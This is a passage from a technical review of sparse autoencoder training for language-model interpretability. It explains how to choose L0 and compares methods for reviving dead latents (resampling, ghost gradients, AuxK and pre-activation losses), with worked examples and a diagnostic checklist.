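Real activations come with no list of true concepts, so researchers need an indirect way to tell whether latents are clean. If they are, most decoder columns should have almost no overlap with a random input, because most concepts are absent from it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso subtract the decoder bias from a batch of $B$ inputs, take the inner product of each with every decoder column, sort all the results from largest to smallest and use the value at position $qB$ as the score, with $q$ at about half the number of latents. A lower score is better, and on the synthetic data it was lowest at the true L0.

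They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, the score rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs near that point also did best across more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can classify texts. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

The figure of 200 is less certain than the direction. The synthetic concepts were orthogonal, and the dictionary had exactly one latent for each, neither of which holds for a language model. By other measures, SAEs do better with fewer active latents. Gao and colleagues found that simple text patterns explained latents less well as $k$ grew. In a TopK SAE with $k = 100$, Anthropic found dozens of latents that fired on more than a tenth of tokens and were mostly uninterpretable, and took this as a reason to aim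 for more sparsity. On GPT-2, latents worked best as classifiers at an L0 of 64 to 128. GPT-2 is about a third as wide as the two newer models, so the best L0 may grow with model width.

The activation rule matters more when L0 is too high. In that range, JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2b were much better at probing than BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds let each latent stay near its own best firing rate, while BatchTopK's single cutoff makes some latents fire too often and others too rarely. On synthetic data, JumpReLU stayed close to the true L0 across a wide range of penalty coefficients. That is an argument for using JumpReLU when the right L0 is unknown, and BatchTopK when the researcher can run a sweep and wants to set L0 directly.

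A sweep on a model with about 2,000 dimensions could start with short runs at $k = 50$, 100, 200 and 400, and take the smallest $k$ before the score climbs. A $k$ that is too small also tends to kill latents, so raising it may fix both problems. Raising $k$ further only to reduce the number of dead latents is a mistake, because the latents it saves are likely to mix concepts again.

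## Reviving dead latents by resampling and ghost gradients

Some latents die even in a careful setup, and more training on the same loss rarely revives them, because a latent that doesn't activate gets no gradient. Resampling overwrites the dead latent's weights. Ghost gradients add a loss term that gives the latent a gradient even when it doesn't activate. Anthropic introduced resampling in October 2023 and ghost gradients in January 2024, but had stopped using both by April 2024.

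### The resampling procedure

Bricken and colleagues trained for a million steps on batches of 8,192 activation vectors. They resampled four times, all within the first tenth of the run:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random sample of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a probability of being drawn that is proportional to the square of its loss.
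4. For each dead latent, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length 1 and use it as the new decoder column.
5. Scale the same input to 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder rows and use it as the new encoder row. Set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for every weight and bias that changed.

If $L_j$ is the loss on input $x_j$ and $\bar r$ is the average length of a live encoder row, the procedure amounts to

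$$P(x_j) = \frac{L_j^2}{\sum_m L_m^2}, \qquad v_i = \frac{x_j}{\|x_j\|_2}, \qquad w_i = 0.2\,\bar r\,\frac{x_j}{\|x_j\|_2}, \qquad b_i = 0$$

Squaring the loss concentrates the new latents on the worst-reconstructed inputs. For three inputs with losses of 1, 2 and 4, the squares are 1, 4 and 16, so the procedure draws the worst input 76% of the time. It would draw that input 57% of the time if the probabilities were proportional to the loss itself.

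The short encoder row keeps the new latent from disrupting a reconstruction that the live latents have mostly got right. Suppose the drawn input has length 10, the live latents already reconstruct 8 of it in the right direction, and live encoder rows have an average length of 1. Ignoring the input bias, a new row of length 1 would give an activation of 10, which would raise the reconstruction to 18 and the squared error from 4 to 64. With a row of length 0.2, the activation is 2 and the reconstruction reaches the correct length of 10. The latent's bias has to change too, because the old one may have kept the latent from firing. If it were −3, the new pre-activation would be −1 and the latent would still not fire on the drawn input.

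Adam's running averages come from the gradients of the old weights, so without a reset they would give the new weights steps of the wrong size. But at Adam's usual decay rate of 0.999, 12,500 steps without a gradient shrink the average of squared gradients to less than a hundred-thousandth of its former value, so the reset has little effect on a latent that has been inactive that long. It matters much more with a short window, since about 90% of the old average remains after 100 steps.

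Resampling costs almost nothing. Its four rounds evaluate about 3.3 million inputs in a run that trains on 8 billion.

### What resampling gains and what it disturbs

Bricken and colleagues report that resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents in the density range where most are interpretable. They also found that it worked better than giving dead latents new random weights. They call their evidence for such choices anecdotal because they made the changes at different times and did not rigorously test each one separately.

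In its February 2024 notes, Anthropic argued that the L1 penalty kills latents before they find a useful direction, which may explain why fresh random weights do worse. If a latent's decoder column reconstructs nothing useful, the penalty pushes the latent down each time it fires, until its encoder row has almost no weight except on a few neurons that are weakly active on every token. Those weights act as an extra negative bias. This would also explain why more than half of Nanda's latents had nearly the same encoder direction. A randomly restarted latent goes through the same process again, whereas one seeded from a badly reconstructed input starts out useful.

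The procedure still causes spikes in the loss, and resampling too often makes training diverge. Two features probably contribute to the spikes. First, a new latent with a zero bias fires on about half of all tokens when activations are centred, so resetting 1,000 latents at once would add about 500 to L0 until training lowers their firing rates. Second, several dead latents can be reset using the same input or very similar ones. In the example above, one new latent filled the gap of 2 exactly, but five identical ones would add 10 and overshoot as badly as a single full-length row.

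Resampling also doesn't remove the causes of dead latents, so a resampled latent can die again. Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead latents depended on the learning rate, batch size, training length and optimiser, and on redundancy in the data from taking too many tokens per document or repeating the dataset. A latent that dies after step 100,000 will probably stay dead for the rest of the 1,000,000-step run.

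### Later versions of resampling

Some later versions seed the latent from the residual rather than the input. Suppose an input consists of concept P at strength 8 and an unrelated concept Q at strength 2, and the live latents reconstruct P perfectly. Scaled to length 1, the input is 0.97 of P plus 0.24 of Q, so a latent seeded from it mostly duplicates a live one. The residual contains only Q, so a latent seeded from the residual points along Q. Seeding from the residual helps less in an L1 SAE, because part of the residual is shrinkage along directions that live latents already cover.

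The algorithm in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) sets a dead latent's decoder column to the normalised residual and its encoder row to 0.1 times that vector. It draws inputs uniformly rather than favouring those with a high loss. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) resets all dead latents from the same input, the one with the largest residual in the current batch. The latents still differ because each decoder column may use only a fixed subset of the dimensions, whereas in an ordinary SAE they would all get the same direction. The method switches resampling off when more than 80% of latents are dead, probably because resetting most of the dictionary at once would disrupt the live latents.

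SAEs with learned thresholds have one more parameter to reset during resampling. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces a training collapse at one site in the language model SmolLM3-3B to thresholds that kept their old values when their latents were resampled. Every run without a threshold reset became partly or fully unstable, and no run with a reset collapsed. The problem occurred only at the site with the widest range of activation values, but the reset takes little compute. The same reasoning applies to JumpReLU, because a latent with a fresh encoder row and an old, high threshold may never fire.

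### How ghost gradients work

Ghost gradients leave the dead latents' weights where they are and train them to reconstruct the residual. On each input, the method of Anthropic has these steps:

1. Compute the residual $e$ and the reconstruction loss as usual.
2. Mark as dead every latent that has not fired for 2 million tokens. Run the SAE a second time with only these latents, replacing ReLU with an exponential.
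3. Scale the output of this second pass to half the length of the residual, and treat the scale factor as a constant when computing gradients.
4. Compute the squared error between the scaled output and the residual.
5. Multiply this error by a factor that makes it equal to the reconstruction loss, and treat that factor as a constant too.
6. Add the result to the total loss.

*A note on ghost grads* writes out the core of the method as equations. With both scale factors included, they are

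$$g = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{dead}} \exp(a_i)\,v_i, \qquad s = \frac{\|e\|_2}{2\,\|g\|_2}, \qquad M = \|s\,g - e\|_2^2, \qquad c = \frac{\|e\|_2^2}{M}$$

and the method adds $c\,M$ to the loss, with $s$ and $c$ held constant.

In a two-dimensional example, the residual is $(4, 0)$ and two dead latents, A and B, have decoder columns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Both have a pre-activation of −1. ReLU would output zero for both, but the exponential outputs 0.37. Their combined output is $(0.37, 0.37)$, which has length 0.52. Half the residual's length is 2, so $s = 3.84$ and the scaled output is $(1.41, 1.41)$. Its squared distance from the residual is $M = 8.69$. The reconstruction loss is 16, so $c = 16/8.69 = 1.84$, and the added term $cM$ is also 16.

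The added term always equals the reconstruction loss, so its value carries no information. Only its gradient matters:

$$\frac{\partial\,(cM)}{\partial a_i} = 2\,c\,s\,\exp(a_i)\;v_i \cdot (s\,g - e)$$

For latent A this is −13.5, so gradient descent raises A's pre-activation and brings it closer to firing on inputs like this one. For latent B it is +7.4, so gradient descent lowers B's pre-activation, as it should, because B's direction does not help reconstruct this residual. B's decoder column also turns toward the residual. A's column, which already points along the residual, tilts slightly away from it, which offsets part of B's output.

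Adding up the gradients of all the dead latents' pre-activations shows when the overall push is upward:

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{dead}} \frac{\partial\,(cM)}{\partial a_i} = c\,\|e\|_2^2\left(\tfrac12 - \cos\varphi\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the dead latents' combined output and the residual. Gradient descent raises the pre-activations on balance when $\cos\varphi$ exceeds one half, or when the angle is below 60 degrees. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and the sum is −6.1. Anthropic's explanation is that the scaled output is shorter than the residual, that the dead latents can lengthen it only by raising their pre-activations, and that the gradient therefore tends to make them live. The formula adds a condition. Random decoder columns start out at nearly 90 degrees to the residual, so they first have to turn toward it.

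The choice of output length and the treatment of $s$ and $c$ as constants are necessary, though they look arbitrary. If the scaled output had the full length of the residual, the bracket would become $2(1 - \cos\varphi)$, which is never negative, so the overall push could never be upward. If the gradient also passed through $s$, any lengthening of the output would cancel out and the sum would be exactly zero. If the gradient passed through $c$, the added term would reduce to the reconstruction loss, and the dead latents would get no gradient at all.

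Anthropic reported that ghost gradients roughly doubled the compute, because every training step includes a second pass for the dead latents. It argued that the extra compute was often justified, since very large SAEs could have more than half their latents dead even with resampling. For example, if 60% of a million latents die, 400,000 remain alive. With about the same compute, a researcher could train 500,000 latents with ghost gradients, and all of them would be usable if none died.

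### How the verdict changed in 2024

In January 2024 Anthropic reported that ghost gradients worked significantly better than resampling. They left very few latents dead, often none, and the resulting SAEs performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live latents.

The next month Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its code had marked every latent as dead for an initial stretch of training, so the ghost loss had been acting on the whole dictionary, including latents that were firing normally. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Anthropic also narrowed its claim about ghost gradients. They had been a big improvement for one-layer language models but made little difference in its first experiments on larger ones, and Anthropic did not understand well when or why they helped.

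In March, Anthropic withdrew its support for ghost gradients. Bug fixes and other changes to its training setup had lowered its losses, and after that several earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference. Anthropic added notices to its January and February entries on ghost gradients, pointing to the March update. By April, it had seen no improvement in loss from either resampling or ghost gradients, but it left open whether resampling low-value live latents might help.

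A separate test, published on 19 April in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, compared L1 SAEs trained with no revival method, with resampling, with the original ghost gradients and with a modified version. The language models ranged from GELU-1L, which has a single layer, to Pythia-2.8B. The SAEs took their input from the neurons inside MLP layers, the outputs of those layers or the residual stream. Google DeepMind compared the SAEs at a given L0 by how well the language model predicted text when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations.

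Ghost gradients kept latents alive and worked better than training with no revival method, but they typically did worse than resampling. Google DeepMind traced this to the scaling step. Because the dead latents' combined output always has half the residual's length, each latent's share of the gradient depends on how many others are dead. A single dead latent can get a gradient thousands of times larger than it would if many were dead. The modified version multiplies the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that are dead, for example by 0.1 when 10% are dead. With this change, ghost gradients performed about as well as resampling across the models, most clearly at an L0 between 20 and 100.

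The fix also suggests why Anthropic's bug helped. When the code treats every latent as dead, each gets a small share of the ghost gradient. Google DeepMind reproduced the effect by varying how long it treated all latents as dead, from 0 to 100,000 steps at a batch size of 4,096. The original method improved steadily as this period grew, while the modified method barely changed.

This explanation is probably incomplete. For a latent whose only gradient comes from the ghost loss, multiplying that loss by a constant hardly changes the steps Adam takes. The size of the ghost loss can still affect the input bias, which the live latents share, and a latent that has just revived. After very large ghost gradients, Adam's running averages would make the revived latent's ordinary updates too small for a while.

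Google DeepMind found several other weaknesses and simplifications:

- Training sometimes diverged when a latent marked as dead fired strongly, because of the exponential. Capping the exponential at 1 for positive pre-activations fixed this without affecting latents that were really dead.
- With a very small L1 penalty, training with ghost gradients could fail, while resampling converged reliably. The SAEs concerned had too high an L0 to be useful anyway.
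- Removing the factor $c$ had little effect.
- Each gradient step took 50% longer, because the decoder ran twice. Total training time rose by about half as much or less, since loading data took a comparable share of it.
- Turning ghost gradients off partway through training did little harm, which would cut the cost further.

Even the modified version gave Google DeepMind no compelling reason to switch, and resampling remained its default.

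Ghost gradients kept latents alive in both laboratories, but the SAEs were no better once the comparison or the rest of the training recipe changed. Counting dead latents would not have revealed this. Anthropic's initial result depended on one-layer models, an early training setup and partly on a bug. A remedy that looks good in one setup may be compensating for a fault elsewhere in it, so it needs testing on more than one size of model, at matched L0, and again after any major fix to the training code.

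The same caution applies to the negative results. Fewer than 1% of latents died under Anthropic's April recipe, so a revival method had almost nothing to revive, and the finding is weak evidence about a run where 40% die. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (May 2024) cited both Anthropic and Google DeepMind for the view that ghost gradients were suboptimal, but its summary did not mention the change that had made them competitive in Google DeepMind's work.

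### Who still has reason to use either method

Resampling remains in use. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) added it to the baselines it compares with its own method, including a JumpReLU SAE, and these baselines then recovered known features substantially better. The same revision also added learning-rate decay and retuned the sparsity, so resampling's share of the gain is unknown.

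Resampling can reach any dead latent, however far below zero its pre-activations were, because it replaces the encoder row and bias outright. This is its main advantage. AuxK with a ReLU cannot reach latents whose pre-activations are always negative. The exponential in ghost gradients can in principle, but it can round to zero when activations are large and unscaled. In AlphaFold3, with encoder rows of length 1, the mean offset shifts pre-activations by about 4,000 in either direction, and in single precision the exponential of anything below about −104 is exactly zero.

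A large offset can also spoil resampling if the seeds are raw inputs. At an outlier severity $\gamma$ of 15, the cosine similarity between two typical inputs is $\gamma^2/(\gamma^2+1)$, or 0.996, so all the resampled latents would point almost exactly along the mean unless the activations are centred first. Simon and colleagues argue more generally that revival methods fail when the geometry of the activations causes dead latents, because these methods treat the problem as one of training dynamics. Their evidence is mainly about AuxK, but the calculation above suggests that resampling has the same weakness.

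Brzozowski and Chung object that revival methods add hyperparameters or operations that gradients cannot pass through, and resampling adds both. The researcher has to choose when to resample, how long a latent must go without activating to count as dead, how many inputs to score and what norm to give the new encoder rows. A poor choice can make training diverge. Even so, resampling is easy to try on an L1 SAE that still has many dead latents after centring and a lower learning rate. In a small trial, the researcher could resample once or twice early in the run, wait for the loss spike to pass, and then check the density histogram to see whether the new latents have settled at useful densities or died again.

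There is less reason to use ghost gradients than resampling, because they need more compute and at best performed equally well. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (December 2025) still used them for L1 SAEs with 2,048 to 8,192 latents, at a fixed weight of 0.1. This is the same reduction that Google DeepMind's version would apply with 10% of latents dead, but it does not adjust as that share changes. Anyone reproducing this setup should at least scale the loss by the dead fraction and cap the exponential.

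The idea of training dead latents on the residual has lasted better than the original ghost gradients loss. In June 2024, Anthropic described Gao et al.'s AuxK loss as a variant of ghost gradients, and *Specialization after Generalization* (2025) calls it "ghost gradients".

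## Reviving dead latents with auxiliary losses

Gao and colleagues introduced the AuxK loss for TopK SAEs. Like ghost gradients, it trains dead latents on the residual, but it omits the exponential and the rescaling. Two other auxiliary losses push silent latents toward firing whether or not that would reduce the reconstruction error. One is the pre-activation loss in Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, and the other is a few lines of code in Overcomplete, a library for training SAEs.

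### How AuxK works

On each input, AuxK takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations and trains them to reconstruct the residual $e$. If $S$ is the set of selected latents,

$$\hat{e} = \sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i)\,v_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Gao and colleagues typically set $\alpha$ to 1/32 and choose $k_{\text{aux}}$ as a power of two close to half the model's width, which gives 512 for GPT-2. Training was not very sensitive to either value. Their definition of the loss does not mention a ReLU, but Simon and colleagues and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* both use one, which determines which latents the loss can affect.

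Take the residual from the ghost-gradient example, $(4, 0)$, and suppose AuxK selects three dead latents:

| Dead latent | Decoder column | Pre-activation | Contribution to ê | Gradient of the auxiliary loss for the pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | −7.0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.3 | (0, 0.3) | +0.6 |
| C | (0.8, 0.6) | −1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Together they output $\hat{e} = (0.5, 0.3)$, which leaves $e - \hat{e} = (3.5, -0.3)$ and a loss of 12.34. For a latent with a positive pre-activation, the gradient is

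$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}}{\partial a_i} = -2\,v_i \cdot (e - \hat{e})$$

Gradient descent therefore slightly lowers B's pre-activation and raises A's, because A's column points along the missing part of the input. A's encoder row moves toward the current input, so similar inputs will activate A more strongly. B's decoder column turns toward the residual, so B may become useful later. C's column also overlaps strongly with the residual, but C gets no gradient because the ReLU outputs zero for it. Multiplying by $\alpha$ scales A's gradient to −0.22 and B's to +0.02.

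If A's pre-activation rises enough to displace a live latent from the top $k$ on some token, A starts to receive gradient from the main loss. It then leaves the list of dead latents for at least 10 million tokens. If it stops reaching the top $k$, it eventually returns to the list, and the auxiliary loss updates it again.

When a latent gets gradient only from the auxiliary loss, Adam largely cancels any constant factor on that loss, as it does with ghost gradients. This probably explains why $\alpha$ matters so little.

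AuxK increases training compute by about 10%, far less than ghost gradients did, because it reuses pre-activations that the encoder has already computed. At large scale, the AuxK loss was very occasionally NaN (not a number), and Gao and colleagues set it to zero on those steps to keep the run from collapsing.

### Details that the short formula leaves open

The residual depends on the live latents, so the auxiliary loss could also send them a gradient, which would train them to leave an error that the dead latents can already reconstruct rather than to reconstruct the input. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) prevents this by treating the residual as a constant, so that the gradient reaches only the dead latents and their decoder columns. *Decided at the Margin* also holds the residual fixed, but there the gradient also reaches the input bias $b_{\text{pre}}$, because the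 encoder subtracts it before computing the pre-activations. Changing $b_{\text{pre}}$ therefore shifts the pre-activations of every latent, live or dead.

The dead latents' output should not include the input bias $b_{\text{pre}}$, because the residual $e$ is the difference between two vectors that both contain the bias, so it cancels. The formula in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* adds $b_{\text{pre}}$ to that output. If the code follows the formula, the dead latents have to reconstruct $e - b_{\text{pre}}$ instead of $e$. For example, with a residual of $(4, 0)$ and a bias of $(0, 10)$, their target would be $(4, -10)$, and they would be trained mostly to cancel the bias.

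The residual also shrinks as the SAE improves. Gao and colleagues normalise the main loss by a constant fixed at the start of training, but normalise the auxiliary loss separately for each token. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) normalises it separately for each batch. Both methods keep the auxiliary loss from shrinking relative to the main loss late in training, when the remaining dead latents may be the hardest to revive.

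### How much of the improvement comes from AuxK

Gao and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents died with neither AuxK nor transpose initialisation, in an ablation on GPT-2 with 2 million latents. With both remedies, 7% died in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations. Because the two runs used different models and numbers of latents, the difference between these rates does not measure the effect of the remedies. The larger run also stopped before convergence for lack of compute, and some of its more than a million dead latents might have revived with more training.

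Gao and colleagues show the ablation runs with AuxK, with transpose initialization and with both only as curves, so they give no figures for the separate effect of each remedy.

Later studies supply part of the missing comparison by adding AuxK to SAEs that already had transpose initialisation. On the attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B described earlier, AuxK reduced dead latents from about 16,100 to 55. *Explanations that Transfer* reports a similar result for its SAEs with 9,216 latents on Gemini embeddings. AuxK reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 with $k = 64$, and from 1,296 to 184 with $k = 128$. The averages with AuxK are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of ±116 and ±153 over three training runs, but the reductions are far larger than these intervals. AuxK can therefore greatly reduce dead latents even when an SAE already has transpose initialisation. Its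 effect without transpose initialisation is less clear, because the only evidence is the curves from Gao and colleagues.

Removing the auxiliary loss from a current recipe has an equally large effect. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3-8B for 50 million tokens without the loss, and 61%, 83% and 78% of latents were dead at layers 9, 18 and 27. In the study's main runs, which used the loss, at least 99% were alive. Fifty million tokens is only five times the usual window for calling a latent dead, so longer training might have revived some latents.

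### Slower recovery in sparser SAEs

AuxK takes longest to revive dead latents when $k$, the number of latents that may fire on each input, is small. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings*, which applies SAEs to embeddings of scientific abstracts, dead latents appeared only in the runs with $k = 16$, and all had revived by the end of training.

The weather study found the same pattern over a wider range of settings. It trained dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 latents, with $k$ from 16 to 256, on activations from the forecasting model GraphCast. All used AuxK with $k_{\text{aux}} = 512$, $\alpha = 1/32$ and a window of 5 million activation vectors. Sparser SAEs took significantly longer to revive their dead latents, especially in large dictionaries, and some were still not using the full dictionary when the data ran out. The amount of data needed to activate 90% of latents followed an approximate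 power law in $k$.

Competition for places among the top $k$ probably explains much of this. A batch of 8,192 vectors with $k = 256$ has about 2.1 million places, or 1,024 for each of 2,048 latents. With $k = 16$ and 16,384 latents, there are only eight places per latent, and established latents fill most of them. AuxK can raise a dead latent's pre-activation, but it can't add places. The study trained on each vector only once and suggests that a different $k_{\text{aux}}$ or $\alpha$ might help in the sparsest cases. A larger $k$ early in training seems at least as promising, because it would add places.

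The same competition may explain why some latents in *SynthSAEBench* counted as dead at low L0 but still fired occasionally. Those SAEs had an auxiliary loss, which may have kept reviving latents that other latents then displaced again.

### Reaching latents with negative pre-activations

Latent C in the example stays dead because its pre-activation is negative. If the pre-activation is negative on every token, AuxK with a ReLU can never revive the latent, which is a large part of why AuxK fails at high outlier severity $\gamma$.

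*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces the ReLU with a leaky rectifier, but only in the auxiliary loss. The leaky rectifier multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero. In a synthetic check, latents with negative pre-activations got no gradient under ReLU and a nonzero gradient under the leaky rectifier, as the math predicts. This check doesn't establish that the gradient revives dead latents.

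This fix probably helps less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, the gradient's sign depends on the input. With a slope of 0.01, C's gradient in the example is about −0.05, so its pre-activation rises, but on an input where the residual points away from C's column, the gradient is positive and pushes the pre-activation further below zero. Second, AuxK selects the dead latents with the largest pre-activations. When thousands of latents are dead because others outrank them, those with positive pre-activations fill all 512 slots, and the always-negative ones get no gradient with either rectifier.

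Anthropic's pre-activation loss avoids both problems because it involves neither selection nor the residual. In the notation for JumpReLU SAEs, where latent $i$ has the threshold $\theta_i$, the published formula is

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\theta_i - f_i(x)\big)\,\|v_i\|_2, \qquad \lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

The formula is ambiguous about $f_i$. Anthropic defines $f_i(x)$ as the output of the JumpReLU, in other words the activation, although the loss is named after the pre-activation. The difference matters for exactly the latents that the loss is meant to help. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.1 and a pre-activation of −3:

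- If $f_i$ is the activation, it is 0, and the bracket is 0.1 however negative the pre-activation is. By the derivatives that Anthropic publishes, the pre-activation gets no gradient. The loss can lower the threshold, but Anthropic stores thresholds as logarithms, so they always stay above zero and the latent never fires.
- If $f_i$ is the pre-activation $a_i$, the bracket is 3.1, and the loss has a gradient of $-\lambda_P \|v_i\|_2$ for the pre-activation. It pushes the latent upward on every token where it is silent, equally hard at −3 and at −0.1.

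Anthropic almost certainly means the pre-activation. The loss's name suggests this, and Anthropic describes the loss as a gradient signal that is present whenever a latent is inactive. Anyone who copies the formula should check that a latent with a negative pre-activation gets a gradient, because under the other reading the code would run without an error but revive none of the latents whose pre-activations are always negative.

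The coefficient has to be tiny because a healthy latent is inactive on almost every token. In a dictionary of a million latents with an L0 of 100, an average latent fires on one token in 10,000, or about three times in Anthropic's batch of 32,768 tokens. The reconstruction loss acts on those three tokens and the pre-activation loss on the other 32,765. With $\lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6}$, the upward pushes from the pre-activation loss add up to $0.098\,\|v_i\|_2$. A single firing contributes about as much through the reconstruction loss if the residual has a component of 0.05 along the latent's column. With $\lambda_P = 1$, the pushes would total about $33{,}000\,\|v_i\|_2$, and the latent would soon fire on almost every token. Anthropic's rule is that the coefficient should be smaller than those of the other losses by a factor of the typical density.

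Recovery is gradual because Adam raises a bias by at most about the learning rate each step. At Anthropic's default learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, the bias alone would need about 15,500 steps to raise a latent's pre-activation from −3 to its threshold of 0.1. Changes to the encoder weights may speed this up or slow it down.

The pre-activation loss contains no information about what the dictionary is missing. Its gradient moves a latent's encoder row toward the average of the inputs on which the latent is silent, which for a dead latent is the mean activation $\mu$. If the activations have a large offset, many revived latents could therefore end up detecting that offset. If the activations are centred, the inputs nearly cancel in the average, so the loss acts mostly on the bias and the latent starts firing with its encoder direction largely unchanged. The reconstruction loss can train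 the latent to represent something useful only after it starts firing.

Anthropic found the loss "extremely helpful in reducing dead features" but did not publish dead-feature counts with and without it. Its recipe also sets the initial biases by firing rate, which should keep many latents from dying even without the loss.

### The loss in the Overcomplete library

The Kempner Institute's *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs*, a documentation page for Overcomplete, offers a simpler loss that works with any activation rule. It finds the latents that did not fire anywhere in the current batch and subtracts their pre-activations from the loss. For a batch of $B$ tokens and $n$ latents, with $S$ now the set of silent latents,

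$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE} - \frac{\beta}{Bn} \sum_{t=1}^{B} \sum_{i \in S} a_{t,i}$$

with $\beta$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. Minimising the loss raises the silent latents' pre-activations. Like Anthropic's loss, it reaches latents with negative pre-activations and takes no account of the residual. The push stops as soon as the latent fires once in a batch.

The weakness of this loss is its one-batch window, which is far too short to distinguish a dead latent from a rare one. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for an elevated hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle under the lungs) that fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples. It was among the most interpretable in the dictionary, with an F1 score of 0.97. If samples were independent, this latent would not fire in about 27% of batches of 4,096, or in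 about 72% of batches of 1,024. In each of those batches, the loss would push the latent toward firing even though it should not fire on any of the samples.

A rare latent can escape the push only by firing about once per batch, so the loss favours densities of at least roughly $1/B$. For a batch of $B = 4{,}096$ tokens, that is about $2 \times 10^{-4}$, or about 2,000 times the $10^{-7}$ floor that AuxK sets with its 10-million-token window. The reconstruction loss counteracts this pressure because each false firing adds error, but weak false firings add very little.

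The Kempner Institute warns that if $\beta$ is too high, the SAE may learn artificial features that satisfy the loss, and the dead count can fall merely because latents have turned into "dense" noise. It recommends using the loss in the early and middle stages of training, then reducing $\beta$ to zero once dictionary use is stable, which gives rare latents time to return to their natural densities. It would be better to count the tokens since each latent last fired, as AuxK does with one counter per latent, and to apply the loss to a latent only after several million tokens without firing.

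### Whether revived latents are useful

All three losses reduce the dead count almost by construction, so a lower count is weak evidence that they improve the dictionary. AuxK has the strongest justification in theory because it trains latents on the actual error. But it lets 512 latents fit that error at once, in SAEs that allow perhaps 32 active latents, and the loss doesn't reward a sparse solution. The dead latents can learn to fit the error jointly, each contributing a little, without any of them representing a concept.

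Some results favour revival. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) trained SAEs with and without an AuxK-type loss, which it calls "Ghost Grad". Without the loss, dead latents increased sharply and the results were consistently worse.

Reconstruction improved more where the share of dead latents fell more. In runs without an auxiliary loss, *Size Doesn't Matter* compared a standard encoder with one that scores latents by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the input vector. At layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, the cosine encoder reduced dead latents from 78% to 28% and increased the variance explained by 7.6%. At layer 18, it reduced dead latents from 83% to 72% and increased the variance explained by only 1.6%. These results at most suggest that reducing dead latents improves reconstruction, because the cosine encoder could have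 improved it in other ways.

*Explanations that Transfer* most directly measures how AuxK affects a practical task. It ranks medical documents by how well their active latents match those of a query, and scores the top ten results from 0 to 100. AuxK raised the number of live latents at $k = 64$ from about 6,500 to almost 9,200, but retrieval on the dataset used for training did not improve. On five other datasets, each tested at two values of $k$, retrieval was worse in three of the ten comparisons and no different in the other seven. The largest drop was from 39.6 to 33.1, on questions about medical science, and the other two were about two points each.

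The revived latents may still represent real concepts. But reviving latents effectively enlarges the dictionary, and in the same study, at a fixed $k$ of up to 256, the smallest dictionary did as well as or better than larger ones on every dataset. When a larger dictionary splits a concept into several narrower ones, a query and a relevant document can activate different latents and no longer match. The weather study's best single-latent detectors of tropical cyclones came from dictionaries of 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and its proposed explanation is that larger dictionaries use separate latents for storms in different regions. Splitting hurts these two tasks but might help a researcher who wants fine distinctions.

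Having many live latents doesn't guarantee quality. In the main runs of *Size Doesn't Matter*, both encoders had at least 99% of latents alive and their reconstruction differed by at most 0.4%, but the cosine encoder did 14.6% better at classifying texts from a few latents.

These comparisons all score whole dictionaries, so they don't separate revived latents from those that never died. A researcher could separate them by recording which latents AuxK ever selected as dead. After training, they could switch off equal numbers of revived and never-dead latents with similar densities, and compare how much the reconstruction error rises. They could also run automated interpretability scoring on both groups. Matching by density matters because revived latents probably fire less often. Density can't replace the interpretability scoring, though, since the radiology study found no correlation between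 how often a latent fired and how interpretable it was.

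## Diagnosing a run that still has dead latents

Suppose a run has centred activations, a transposed encoder and an AuxK loss, and 40% of its latents are still dead. That percentage could result from low-rank activations, too high a learning rate, too small a $k$, too short a counting window or several kinds of bug. The checks below narrow the list. The quickest come first, and if the run saved checkpoints, only the last two need new training.

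### Verify the count and its window

An agent can freeze the trained SAE, run 10 million held-out tokens through it and record how often each latent fires. It can then compare the number of silent latents after 1 million, 3 million and 10 million tokens. If the number keeps falling, many of those latents are rare rather than dead. If it levels off, the token window is not too short. A large difference between this count and the one in the training log suggests a bug, such as an evaluation script that skips the input scaling used in training.

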